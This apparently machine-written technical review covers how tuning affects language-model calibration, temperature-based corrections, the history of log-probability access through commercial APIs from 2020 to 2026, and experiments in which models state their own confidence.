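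Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison for token probabilities in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. They read the probabilities of the option letters on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. These are their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Version | ECE |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.5% |
| Tuned on instruction examples | 17.0% |
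| Tuned with repeated rounds of DPO | 23.3% |

Different groups made the two tuned versions with different data, so the table doesn't cleanly show the effect of each tuning stage. The research institute Ai2 released successive stages of a tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which allow a cleaner comparison. ECE on the same questions was 14.9% after supervised tuning and 25.1% after DPO, and it barely changed, to 25.2%, after a final round of reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

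Supervised tuning looks less harmless here than in the Mistral comparison. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on data like the training data, and example conversations with an assistant are not much like a medical exam. Still, training with a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration in practice.

Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. Base models became underconfident when they worked through mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder, mostly competition-level ones. So after a long trace, the final token can have a probability near 1, as in Welch and colleagues' experiments, while the share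 of samples that agree on an answer is too low for the model's accuracy.

To test the mechanism more directly, the Apple researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to produce final answers directly from the question, in the same distribution as the model's own. They did this for short answers, full sentences and reasoned answers on the grade-school set. Where the add-on succeeded, the original model was well calibrated. The add-on did badly on the reasoned answers and on the smallest model's sentences, and the original models were poorly calibrated there too. These results support the theory, but they are only fifteen points from one model family and one dataset.

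### Overconfident is not the same as uninformative

Suppose a base model gives three options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and that it is calibrated, so answers like this one are right 70% of the time. Now raise each probability to the power 2.5 and rescale:

- 0.70^2.5 = 0.410
- 0.20^2.5 = 0.018
- 0.10^2.5 = 0.003

Dividing by the total, 0.431, gives new probabilities of about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Accuracy is still 70%, because the same option is the most likely, but the model is now overconfident by 25 points, about as much as the DPO models above. No information is lost, because applying a temperature of 2.5 raises the probabilities to the power 1/2.5 and renormalizes them, which gives back 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

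In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested the calibration of models that Anthropic had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The tuned models looked very poorly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. That one value worked for all three suggests that tuning had sharpened the probabilities in much the same way across them. Kadavath and colleagues also cite a separate gender bias result, in which RLHF models scored about the same as a base model run at a lower temperature. They called the temperature test a quick experiment and published curves without error figures. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can undo.

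Suppose a second question started with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for its three options, and tuning pushed the top one to 0.95 as well. The model would then be equally confident in an answer that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time. A single temperature would give both answers about the same confidence, somewhere between 40% and 70%. The model would have lost discrimination, the ability to tell these cases apart by confidence, and recovering it would take information from another source.

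Even uniform sharpening has some effect on discrimination when there are more than two options. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and another has 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14. The first has the higher top probability, but raising all the probabilities to the power 2.5 and renormalizing reverses the order, giving 0.73 for the first and 0.92 for the second. Recalibrating a tuned model can therefore change its AUROC slightly.

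Recalibrating answer frequencies is harder. Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature to the frequencies from ten samples and reported the ECE before and after.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 → 0.097 | 0.256 → 0.180 | 0.451 → 0.317 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.067 | 0.219 → 0.165 | 0.445 → 0.334 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.089 | 0.181 → 0.176 | 0.409 → 0.368 |
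| Llama 2 70B chat | 0.151 → 0.124 | 0.266 → 0.189 | 0.405 → 0.361 |

Some of the errors shrank by a third and others hardly changed, probably in part because the correction has no effect when all ten samples agree. That answer then has a share of 1 and every other answer has 0, and raising 1 or 0 to any power leaves it unchanged. These are the questions on which the model is most overconfident. Drawing twenty samples instead of ten did not meaningfully improve GPT-3.5's calibration, as one would expect if it gives the same answer nearly every time. Claude 2's rare answers were also left out of the count because the researchers kept its default setting, which samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of the probability.

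A user with access to the token probabilities can recover the rare answers by flattening the probabilities before sampling. If the interface returns only finished text, the user can do this only if it also offers a temperature setting that goes high enough.

### Correcting a tuned model with a base model

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. Luo and colleagues used a base model instead. They gave the base model and the tuned model the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions, then looked for the temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

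Naively copying the base model's confidence makes the tuned model underconfident. When the two models choose different options, the base model's probabilities describe how likely its own choice is to be right, and the tuned model is usually more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the base model is right 30% of the time and the tuned model 50%. A tuned model that copied a perfectly calibrated base model would be underconfident by 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 4 percentage points overall.

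The researchers also argue that a disagreement drives the best temperature to infinity whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an even share of the probability. That is true with two options but not always with four. For example, if the tuned model splits its probability 0.73 to 0.27 between two of the four options, and the base model splits its own 0.2 to 0.8 between the same two, a finite temperature fits best. The problem did occur in practice when they fitted a 9-billion-parameter chat model on its disagreements alone, and the temperature climbed steadily to a very high value.

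Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) fits the temperature only on questions where the base and chat models choose the same option. Averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU, it cut the expected calibration error of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling fitted to correct answers reached 9.7%. DACA did as well without correct answers because MMLU sets aside few labelled questions per subject for fitting.

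The base model can be a different model from the one that was tuned. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so the researchers used three small open models instead and tested the result on MedMCQA.

| Base model used to correct GPT-4o | Base model's own ECE | GPT-4o's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.4% | 7.0% |

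GPT-4o's Brier score also improved, from 0.216 to 0.148 with Gemma. A far smaller model can supply the correction because it contributes only one number, the temperature, while all the differences between questions still come from GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's 21.2% appears to be a token-probability figure like the others, because the researchers describe one procedure for all multiple-choice tests and no separate one for GPT-4o. The prompt tells the model to give only the correct option, and the researchers measure confidence as the probability that each option letter is the next token. They treat confidence that a model states in words as a competing method.

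DACA's results also help separate the two kinds of damage, both of which raise the Brier score. For Ai2's Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.237 after supervised tuning and 0.282 after both DPO and the final reinforcement learning. Temperature correction lowered these scores to 0.213, 0.212 and 0.212. Adjusting a single number, the temperature, thus removed nearly all the extra error from DPO. This suggests that DPO did not scramble which questions the model was sure about, since that would be expected to leave its corrected score worse.

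Free-form answers came out much worse. For these the researchers used P(True) on each model's own answers to TruthfulQA. Correction lowered the ECE of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 31.0% to 5.2%, but its corrected Brier score was 0.252 and those of the other five models ranged from 0.253 to 0.331, so none beat the 0.25 of a constant 50%. The correction had removed the overconfidence, but the remaining scores were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment doesn't include the base models' Brier scores on the same task, so it can't show whether tuning destroyed this information or the models never had it. TruthfulQA's questions are also designed to mislead.

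The paper also reports that when models decline to answer below a fixed confidence, the recalibrated ones are more accurate on the questions they do answer. This doesn't necessarily mean they have become better at ranking questions by confidence. Lowering a model's confidence means fewer answers pass a threshold of 0.9, so the remaining answers are more accurate even if the ranking hasn't changed.

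Several of the same researchers followed up with *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. They converted the internal state at each layer into probabilities for the answer options. In the early layers the two versions hardly differed. When both chose the same option, their probabilities stayed close through almost all the layers, and the tuned model was more confident at the end. When they chose different options, their probabilities diverged sharply at one intermediate layer. So on questions where the models agree, tuning seems to have mainly changed the model's confidence in its answer rather than how it reaches that answer.

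The new method, Dual-Align, also uses the disagreements. It measures how a model's commitment to its choice is spread over the layers after the split, and looks for a temperature that makes the tuned model's spread resemble the base model's. The table gives ECE for two tuned models.

| Tuned model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
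| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, DACA achieved only a drop from 23.8% to 16.8%, while Dual-Align reached 5.2%. Dual-Align needs the internal layers of both models, so it can't be used on GPT-4o or any other model available only through a commercial interface. It still produces a single temperature, so, like the 2022 repair, it can't restore lost discrimination.

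### When the first token is not the answer

These multiple-choice figures come from setups that steer the model into replying with a letter. Otherwise, a tuned model may follow "Answer:" with "The correct answer is" or start to work through the problem, so the next token is not a letter. When Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 on medical exams, they prevented this with a setting in OpenAI's interface that adds a constant to the score of chosen tokens. They added 25 to the score of each option letter, which multiplies its weight by about 72 billion, so the model practically always produces a letter. The ratios between the letters' weights stay the same.

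The resulting confidence can be based on a small share of the model's probability. Suppose a tuned model gives 98% of its probability to opening with a sentence and divides the other 2% between C (1.2%), A (0.6%), B (0.1%) and D (0.1%). If it is forced to choose a letter, it picks C with a confidence of 0.60. But it would start with a letter only one time in fifty, and the sentence it would otherwise write may well give A as the answer.

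*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a paper by Apple researchers, reports that some models, especially from the Qwen family, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word. The researchers had to discard mathematics answers with more than 15 characters before the first line break.

A model's immediate answer sometimes differs from the one it reaches after writing out its reasoning. In Welch and colleagues' tests, prompting a vision-language model to reason first raised its accuracy on mathematics questions by 6.8 percentage points, so its answer must have changed on at least 6.8% of them. A temperature fitted to the direct answers corrects the confidence in those answers but not in the ones reached by reasoning.

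## Which probabilities the commercial APIs returned, 2020 to 2026

Luo and colleagues could correct GPT-4o's overconfidence because OpenAI's API, the interface other people's programs use to access its models, returned the probabilities of the option letters. By September 2026, the API returned no probabilities for OpenAI's strongest model. Access to probabilities closed in stages and differed from company to company.

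| Date | Models | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | Chosen token, a few alternatives, and probabilities for text the caller supplied |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT's model, then GPT-4 | Text only |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's chat models | Chosen token and a short list of alternatives |
| September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | Text only |
| 2025 | Some Gemini models | Chosen token and a short list of alternatives |
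| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Text only |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.2 | Chosen token and alternatives, with reasoning switched off |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Text only |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Text only |
| All years | Claude | Text only |

### What each level of access allows

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give researchers the most access. A researcher who runs one can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, inspect the internal layers, and compute the probability of any text, including text the model would never write. An API could not easily return all of this, because a 200-token answer from a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary comes with 20 million probabilities.

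| What the researcher can read | Confidence methods that still work |
|---|---|
| Full distribution, from downloaded weights | All of them, including P(IK) and corrections that use internal layers |
| The top few tokens | Option-letter probabilities, P(True), temperature scaling over the listed options, answer probability |
| The chosen token only | Answer probability, semantic entropy weighted by probability, most of P(True) |
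| Text only | Stated confidence, answer frequency, semantic entropy from counts |

For lettered multiple choice, the probabilities of the top few tokens are nearly as good as the full distribution. Suppose an API returns five tokens: "B" at 0.62, "B" with a space in front at 0.20, "The" at 0.10, "C" at 0.04 and "It" at 0.02. These add up to 0.98, so A and D share at most 0.02. After rescaling to the four letters, the confidence in B is between about 0.93 and 0.95. If the API returned only the chosen token's probability, a researcher would see 0.62 and couldn't tell that another 0.20 belonged to the same letter.

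The chosen token's probability is enough to compute scores that multiply or average token probabilities over a whole answer. It is also P(True) when the model replies "True", and it sets an upper limit on P(True) when the model replies "False". For example, if the model replies "False" with a probability of 0.7, P(True) is at most 0.3.

When an API returns only text, a researcher can still estimate P(True) by asking the true/false question many times at temperature 1 and counting how often the model answers "true". The estimate is imprecise even after many calls. If the underlying probability is 0.8, the standard error after 25 replies is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 25, or 0.08, so the estimate is typically off by several percentage points. Text-only access doesn't affect stated confidence or answer frequency, since both need only the text.

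### GPT-3 and the first chat models

OpenAI opened its API to selected users in June 2020. Callers could request the log-probability of each token GPT-3 wrote and of a few likely alternatives, and could also have the prompt returned with its own log-probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues needed the prompt log-probabilities in 2021 to score answers such as "whirlpool bath", which GPT-3 was unlikely to write on its own.

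On March 1, 2023, OpenAI released the model behind ChatGPT to developers through a new chat interface, which had no setting for log-probabilities. GPT-4 arrived through the same interface two weeks later. The older interface kept running, and until January 2024 it returned log-probabilities for text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model tuned with RLHF. Outside researchers could therefore get token probabilities from a tuned OpenAI model throughout 2023, but not from ChatGPT or GPT-4, the models most people were asking about. Nori and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and OpenAI, published GPT-4's calibration on medical exams in March 2023.

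OpenAI added the settings logprobs and top_logprobs to its chat API on December 15, 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The first returns the log-probability of each chosen token, and the second adds a list of alternative tokens. The list was limited to five tokens at first and later to 20, which is the maximum given for GPT-5.2 in the documentation of AI/ML API, a reseller of access to other companies' models.

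OpenAI's chat interface gives users less probability information than they had with GPT-3. It returns probabilities only for tokens the model writes, so users cannot score text they supply. When the model writes a token outside its 20 most likely, OpenAI returns a placeholder of −9999 instead of the true log-probability. Anyone averaging log-probabilities over an answer has to check for these placeholders, because one among 20 tokens lowers the average to about −500.

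### Reasoning models

OpenAI's newest models returned log-probabilities for nine months, until the company released o1-preview and o1-mini on September 12, 2024. These models write a hidden reasoning trace before they answer. They returned no log-probabilities, and OpenAI fixed their temperature at 1. Users who needed probabilities could still use GPT-4o, which OpenAI continued to sell.

That got harder with GPT-5, which came out on August 7, 2025, and also reasons before it answers. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used GPT-4o's log-probabilities to judge how far to trust answers drawn from retrieved documents had to remove them on moving to GPT-5 mini, and asked whether anyone had another way to score confidence. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a request to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano raises an error if it sets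 logprobs, temperature or top_p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user tested a GPT-5 chat variant that skipped reasoning and found that it accepted a custom temperature but not logprobs.

Token probabilities became partly available again in November 2025. GPT-5.1 had a reasoning setting called "none", which makes the model answer straight away, and both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 used it by default. GPT-5.2 supports logprobs, temperature and top_p at that setting, but requests that include them fail at any other. A single request could therefore return token probabilities or use hidden reasoning, but not both.

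OpenAI also advises users of the "none" setting to prompt the model to outline its steps before it answers. The steps then become ordinary output, so their token probabilities should be readable. But the final answer still follows from those steps, so its probability may be as uninformative as in Welch and colleagues' tests. The lack of this probability for reasoning models may therefore matter less than it seems.

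Even where OpenAI supported log-probabilities, its API sometimes failed to return them. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.1 returned the five alternative tokens one of them requested. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's probability but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.4 later returned 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted a confidence for each classification label got an empty list from both models after asking for replies in a fixed machine-readable format. GPT-4.1 returned the probabilities under the same conditions. These are reports from a few users, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults since, but experiments run in those months could use only the probabilities the API returned.

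GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, has no "none" setting for reasoning, and OpenAI lists logprobs and custom values of temperature and top_p as unsupported. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these parameters whenever reasoning is on, which implies that they work when it is off. Among the other models of that generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna let users switch reasoning off, but GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't.

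OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as its new frontier model and Sol as its model for everyday work. Neither returns probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers who used the "none" reasoning setting to switch to "low" and leave out logprobs, top_logprobs, temperature and top_p. In late 2026, researchers can still get token probabilities from some of OpenAI's cheaper models with reasoning switched off, but not from its best models.

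### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's API returns text from its Claude models but no token probabilities. The company's compatibility service lets programs written for OpenAI's API run on Claude, but the documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists logprobs and top_logprobs as "ignored". A program that requests them gets an empty field and no error message. Token-probability results for Anthropic's models, such as those of Kadavath and colleagues, therefore come from the company's own researchers.

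Anthropic has also removed users' control over sampling. Users could set any temperature from 0 to 1, according to the September 2025 version of Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* page. From Claude 4.7 on, the service returns an error for a temperature below 1 and lowers anything above 1 to 1, so 1 is the only possible value. The only top_p it accepts is 0.99. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, reasons on every request. Users of Fable 5.2 therefore can't choose the direct answer that GPT-5.2 gives at "none".

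Google's Gemini API has been more open. By 2025 it could return the chosen token's log-probability and a short list of alternatives, but only for some models. Google also kept the temperature adjustable, but when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it strongly recommended leaving the value at 1.

### Repeated sampling at a fixed temperature

When an API fixes the temperature at 1, the model samples from its unaltered distribution, so the frequency of an answer across repeated samples still estimates the model's probability of giving it.

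Users do lose the ability to look into the tails. Suppose an answer is one token, a model gives its favourite 0.99 on one question and 0.9999 on another, and a single rival gets the rest. Ten samples at temperature 1 are unanimous about 90% of the time on the first question and 99.9% of the time on the second, so a researcher usually sees ten out of ten on both. At temperature 2 the favourites' probabilities flatten to 0.909 and 0.990, and the chance of ten identical answers falls to 38% and 90%. The two questions now usually look different, and a researcher who knows the temperature can convert the counts back. OpenAI's chat interface allowed temperatures up to 2 for its earlier models. Anthropic's limit was 1 even when users could adjust the value. (The trick suits short answers. On long ones a high temperature also produces gibberish.)

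Top_p can completely hide a model's uncertainty. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.995 and another 0.005, a top_p of 0.99 keeps only the first, because its probability alone exceeds 0.99. Every sample will then return that answer.

Many experiments take one answer at a temperature near 0 as the model's best attempt, then draw others at temperature 1 to see how many agree with it. When an API fixes the temperature at 1, researchers have to use the most frequent answer as the prediction or score a random one.

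Anthropic's compatibility service returns exactly one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Rojas gives GPT-6.2 Astra's list price as $40 per million output tokens. At that price, ten samples of 1,000 tokens each cost 40 cents, and a test of 1,000 questions with ten samples each costs $400, excluding input tokens.

### Why companies withhold probabilities

OpenAI's guides for GPT-5.2, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 list the settings the models reject but don't explain why. The clearest publicly documented reason is secrecy. In March 2024 two groups, Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues, showed that the probabilities returned by commercial APIs could reveal proprietary details of the underlying models. OpenAI changed its API after Carlini's group privately disclosed the problem. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI kept offering log-probabilities and released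 GPT-4o with them in May 2024.

Competition may be a stronger reason to withhold token probabilities for reasoning models. When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons, and token probabilities would give a rival more to train on than text does. OpenAI was referring to traces, so applying its reason to token probabilities is an inference. Watermarking may help explain the fixed sampling settings. Anthropic warns that, depending on the model, text generated with a custom temperature or top_p might not carry its watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as Claude's, but it doesn't present this as the reason for the restriction.

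### The "black-box" label

Within weeks of the ChatGPT API's launch, papers began to cite the missing probabilities as a reason to use other methods. In March 2023, Manakul, Liusie and Gales published SelfCheckGPT, which detects invented facts by comparing several samples. One reason they gave for the method was that systems such as ChatGPT might not provide output probabilities. In June, Xiong and colleagues argued that methods relying on a model's internal information had become less suitable for closed commercial APIs, and they tested stated confidence and agreement between samples instead. Tian and colleagues used answer frequencies for the same reason.

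These papers popularised "black-box" for methods that need only text. The terms for other methods are less settled. Manakul and colleagues call methods that use token probabilities "grey-box" and keep "white-box" for those that use the model's internals, while others use "white-box" for both. The "black-box" label is also a poor guide to what access a model allowed at a given time. GPT-4 was a black box in June 2023, but from that December researchers could get token probabilities from OpenAI's chat models. Text-only methods still had a practical advantage, because researchers could run them unchanged on Claude.

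Open-weight models gave full access to token probabilities throughout this period. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 still returned only text. OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. Anyone can read every token probability in gpt-oss, including those in the reasoning trace. Researchers turned to text-only methods in 2023 because they wanted results about particular commercial models, and for those they had little choice. Outside researchers can run some experiments only on open models. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could repeat Welch and colleagues' masking test on GPT-6.2.

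## Asking the model to state its confidence

Anyone who can send GPT-6.2 a question can also ask it how likely its answer is to be right. The reply is ordinary text, so this works through every commercial API and adds only a few tokens to each answer. The percentage applies to the claim rather than its wording, so the model can give the same 90% whether it writes "Paris" or "It's Paris". It can also state high confidence in one answer to a question that has 46 correct answers. However, the percentage is not guaranteed to match the model's accuracy. Experiments since 2022 suggest that stated percentages are usually somewhat informative about whether an answer is right, but that they change much less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

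### What the prompt asks for

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a probability in one reply. Tian and colleagues asked the model for its best guess, as short as possible, and then the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. They forbade any other text so that a program could read both values. For multiple-choice questions, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also explains the scale to the model, with 100 meaning complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options.

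Some researchers split the request into two turns, so that the model answers first and then rates its answer. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, instead asked for the rating in a new conversation, where the prompt called the answer only a "possible answer". They reasoned that people spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own. This method is close to P(True), except that the model writes a percentage, so token probabilities aren't needed.

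In another variant, Tian and colleagues asked the model for two or four guesses, each with a probability, and took the guess with the highest probability as its answer. The idea comes from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering an alternative. The format also lowers the stated probabilities, since a model that assigns 0.9 to the first of four guesses has only 0.1 left for the other three.

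A researcher can also ask the model for a probability for each option. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this with multiple-choice questions and rescaled the numbers when they didn't add up to 1. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) did it for classification tasks with up to 60 labels. In the paper's example, the model read a sentence from someone feeling "quite sad" and gave sadness a probability of 0.8, four other emotions 0.05 each and surprise 0.

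The model can answer with a phrase instead of a number. Tian and colleagues supplied a list of phrases from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance" and turned each phrase into a probability in two ways. The first used a social media survey in which 123 people gave the probabilities that such phrases suggested to them. The second used questions with known answers. If the model is right on 55% of the questions where it writes "Likely", "Likely" counts as 0.55. Because this second method corrects the model's errors with labelled data, the fair comparison is with other scores that are also corrected with labelled data.

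Temperature scaling can also correct stated probabilities, but Wang and colleagues point out that the usual formula applies a softmax to the model's raw scores, and a stated probability has already been through something like a softmax. Applying it again at a temperature of 1 turns 0.99 and 0.01 into about 0.73 and 0.27, and with two labels no result can exceed about 0.73. On a set of film reviews, the stated probabilities were overconfident and needed flattening, but the extra softmax flattened them too much, so the fitted temperature was 0.31, which sharpens them.

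The remedy is to take the logarithms of the stated probabilities before applying temperature scaling. At a temperature of 2, 0.99 and 0.01 then become 0.91 and 0.09. This correction cut Claude 2's expected calibration error (ECE) on the 60-label task from 14.5% to 7.2%.

### Training GPT-3 to state a percentage

In 2020, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, got GPT-3 to state its uncertainty on simple trivia by putting worked examples in the prompt. Lin and colleagues later tested whether a model could learn to do this accurately and whether the skill would carry over to unfamiliar questions. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths there are so unlike a person's that copying human confidence wouldn't help. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of task, subdivided by number of digits and number format.

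For training they used only addition, subtraction and related tasks such as rounding. They generated 100 questions of each sub-type, had the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 answer them and calculated the share it got right. That share became the confidence label for every answer of the sub-type, whether or not the answer was correct. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, the nearest 100, but the label is 19% because it got only 19% of such questions right. This produced about 10,000 labelled answers, but they stopped training after about 2,700 because further training improved the fit to the labels without improving the predictions for individual answers.

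They then tested the model on two sets of new kinds of question. In one set, each question had several correct answers, as when the model was asked to name any prime below 208. The other set covered multiplication, division and remainders. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on the questions with several answers, so to be well calibrated the model had to state much higher confidence than in its training examples. GPT-3's answers stayed fixed throughout, and only its stated confidence changed. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so a model that always stated 50% would get 25.

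| Confidence signal | Several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| One constant value, chosen on the training tasks | 34.1 | 15.3 |

Stated confidence clearly did best on the questions with several correct answers, where an answer's own probability fails in principle. But the stated percentages were too low, and the score of 22.0 was not far below the 25 that a constant 50% would get. On multiplication and division, where each question has one short answer, stated confidence did worse than a token probability that needed no training, and no better than the constant.

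Lin and colleagues also trained the model on multiplication and division and tested it on addition and subtraction, where the token probability was again slightly better, scoring 15.5 against 17.0 for stated confidence. On the questions with several answers, stated confidence lost most of its lead, scoring 36.3 against 37.4 for the token probability. GPT-3 is so poor at multiplication and division that the training labels contained hardly any percentages above 50, and the trained model seemed to produce only percentages that appeared in its training data.

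A version with words did about as well overall. It used five categories, each covering a fifth of the scale, and scored 29.0 on the questions with several answers and 12.7 on multiplication and division. Naming the categories "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better than naming them "lowest" to "highest". The model was apparently learning the names as a code, and the ordinary meaning of words like "high" gave it no advantage.

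The trained model might simply have learned that long numbers are hard. To check, the researchers fitted a small statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division it scored 17.7, clearly worse than the word version's 12.7 (lower is better). On the questions with several answers it scored 29.7, almost the same as the word version's 29.0, so only the multiplication and division questions give evidence against this explanation. There was also some evidence that the trained model wasn't just repeating its token probabilities, because the question types where its stated confidence did well overlapped only moderately with those where its token probabilities did.

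With fifty examples in the prompt and no training, GPT-3 came close to the trained model. The researchers drew new examples for each question because the model tended to copy the last one when the list was fixed. They calculated confidence by averaging GPT-3's five most likely next tokens, weighted by probability, rather than using the percentage it wrote. A 60% probability on "70" and 40% on "50" would therefore count as a confidence of 62%. This calculation needs token probabilities, so outsiders could not have run it on ChatGPT a year later.

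### Asking chat models without training them

In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked models to state their confidence without first training them to do so. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. They used a GPT model to check whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

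The paper compares stated confidence with what it calls the model's probability for its answer. This probability is the answer's frequency over ten samples, as in the paper's comparison of Llama 2's base and chat versions, so the paper doesn't directly test stated confidence against token probabilities. The table gives the ECE for answer frequency and then for stated confidence, using the prompt that asks for four guesses in one reply.

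| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 → 0.054 | 0.256 → 0.065 | 0.451 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.041 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.445 → 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.075 | 0.216 → 0.151 | 0.432 → 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.409 → 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 0.151 → 0.069 | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.405 → 0.231 |

Calibration improved in almost every case, often by half or more. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the prompt, as the expected calibration error (ECE) figures for GPT-3.5 show.

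| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, probability in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One guess, probability in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Explanation and one guess, probability in a second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Four guesses, probabilities in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Four guesses, probabilities in a second turn | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
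| Phrase, converted with the survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, converted with labelled questions | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

When the model gave one guess, its stated probability on SciQ was barely better than answer frequency (0.234 against 0.256), and asking for the probability in a second turn made it worse than answer frequency. Most of the gain on science questions came from asking for more guesses. Having the model explain its thinking first didn't reliably help. Tian and colleagues also tried P(True), which they had to estimate by sampling true/false replies. For GPT-3.5, P(True) was worse than answer frequency on all three datasets.

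Users also need confidence scores that rank correct answers above wrong ones, and the gains in ranking were much less consistent than the gains in calibration. The next table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, where higher is better. The arrows again run from answer frequency to stated confidence with four guesses.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
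|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.950 → 0.959 | 0.820 → 0.815 | 0.462 → 0.619 |
| Claude 1 | 0.915 → 0.814 | 0.786 → 0.667 | 0.418 → 0.377 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 0.865 → 0.816 | 0.707 → 0.648 | 0.407 → 0.465 |

Claude 1 got worse on all three sets, and Llama 2 on two of them. Some of this may be due to lower accuracy, which also lowers the area, because one method answers with the most common of ten samples and the other with the top guess from a single reply.

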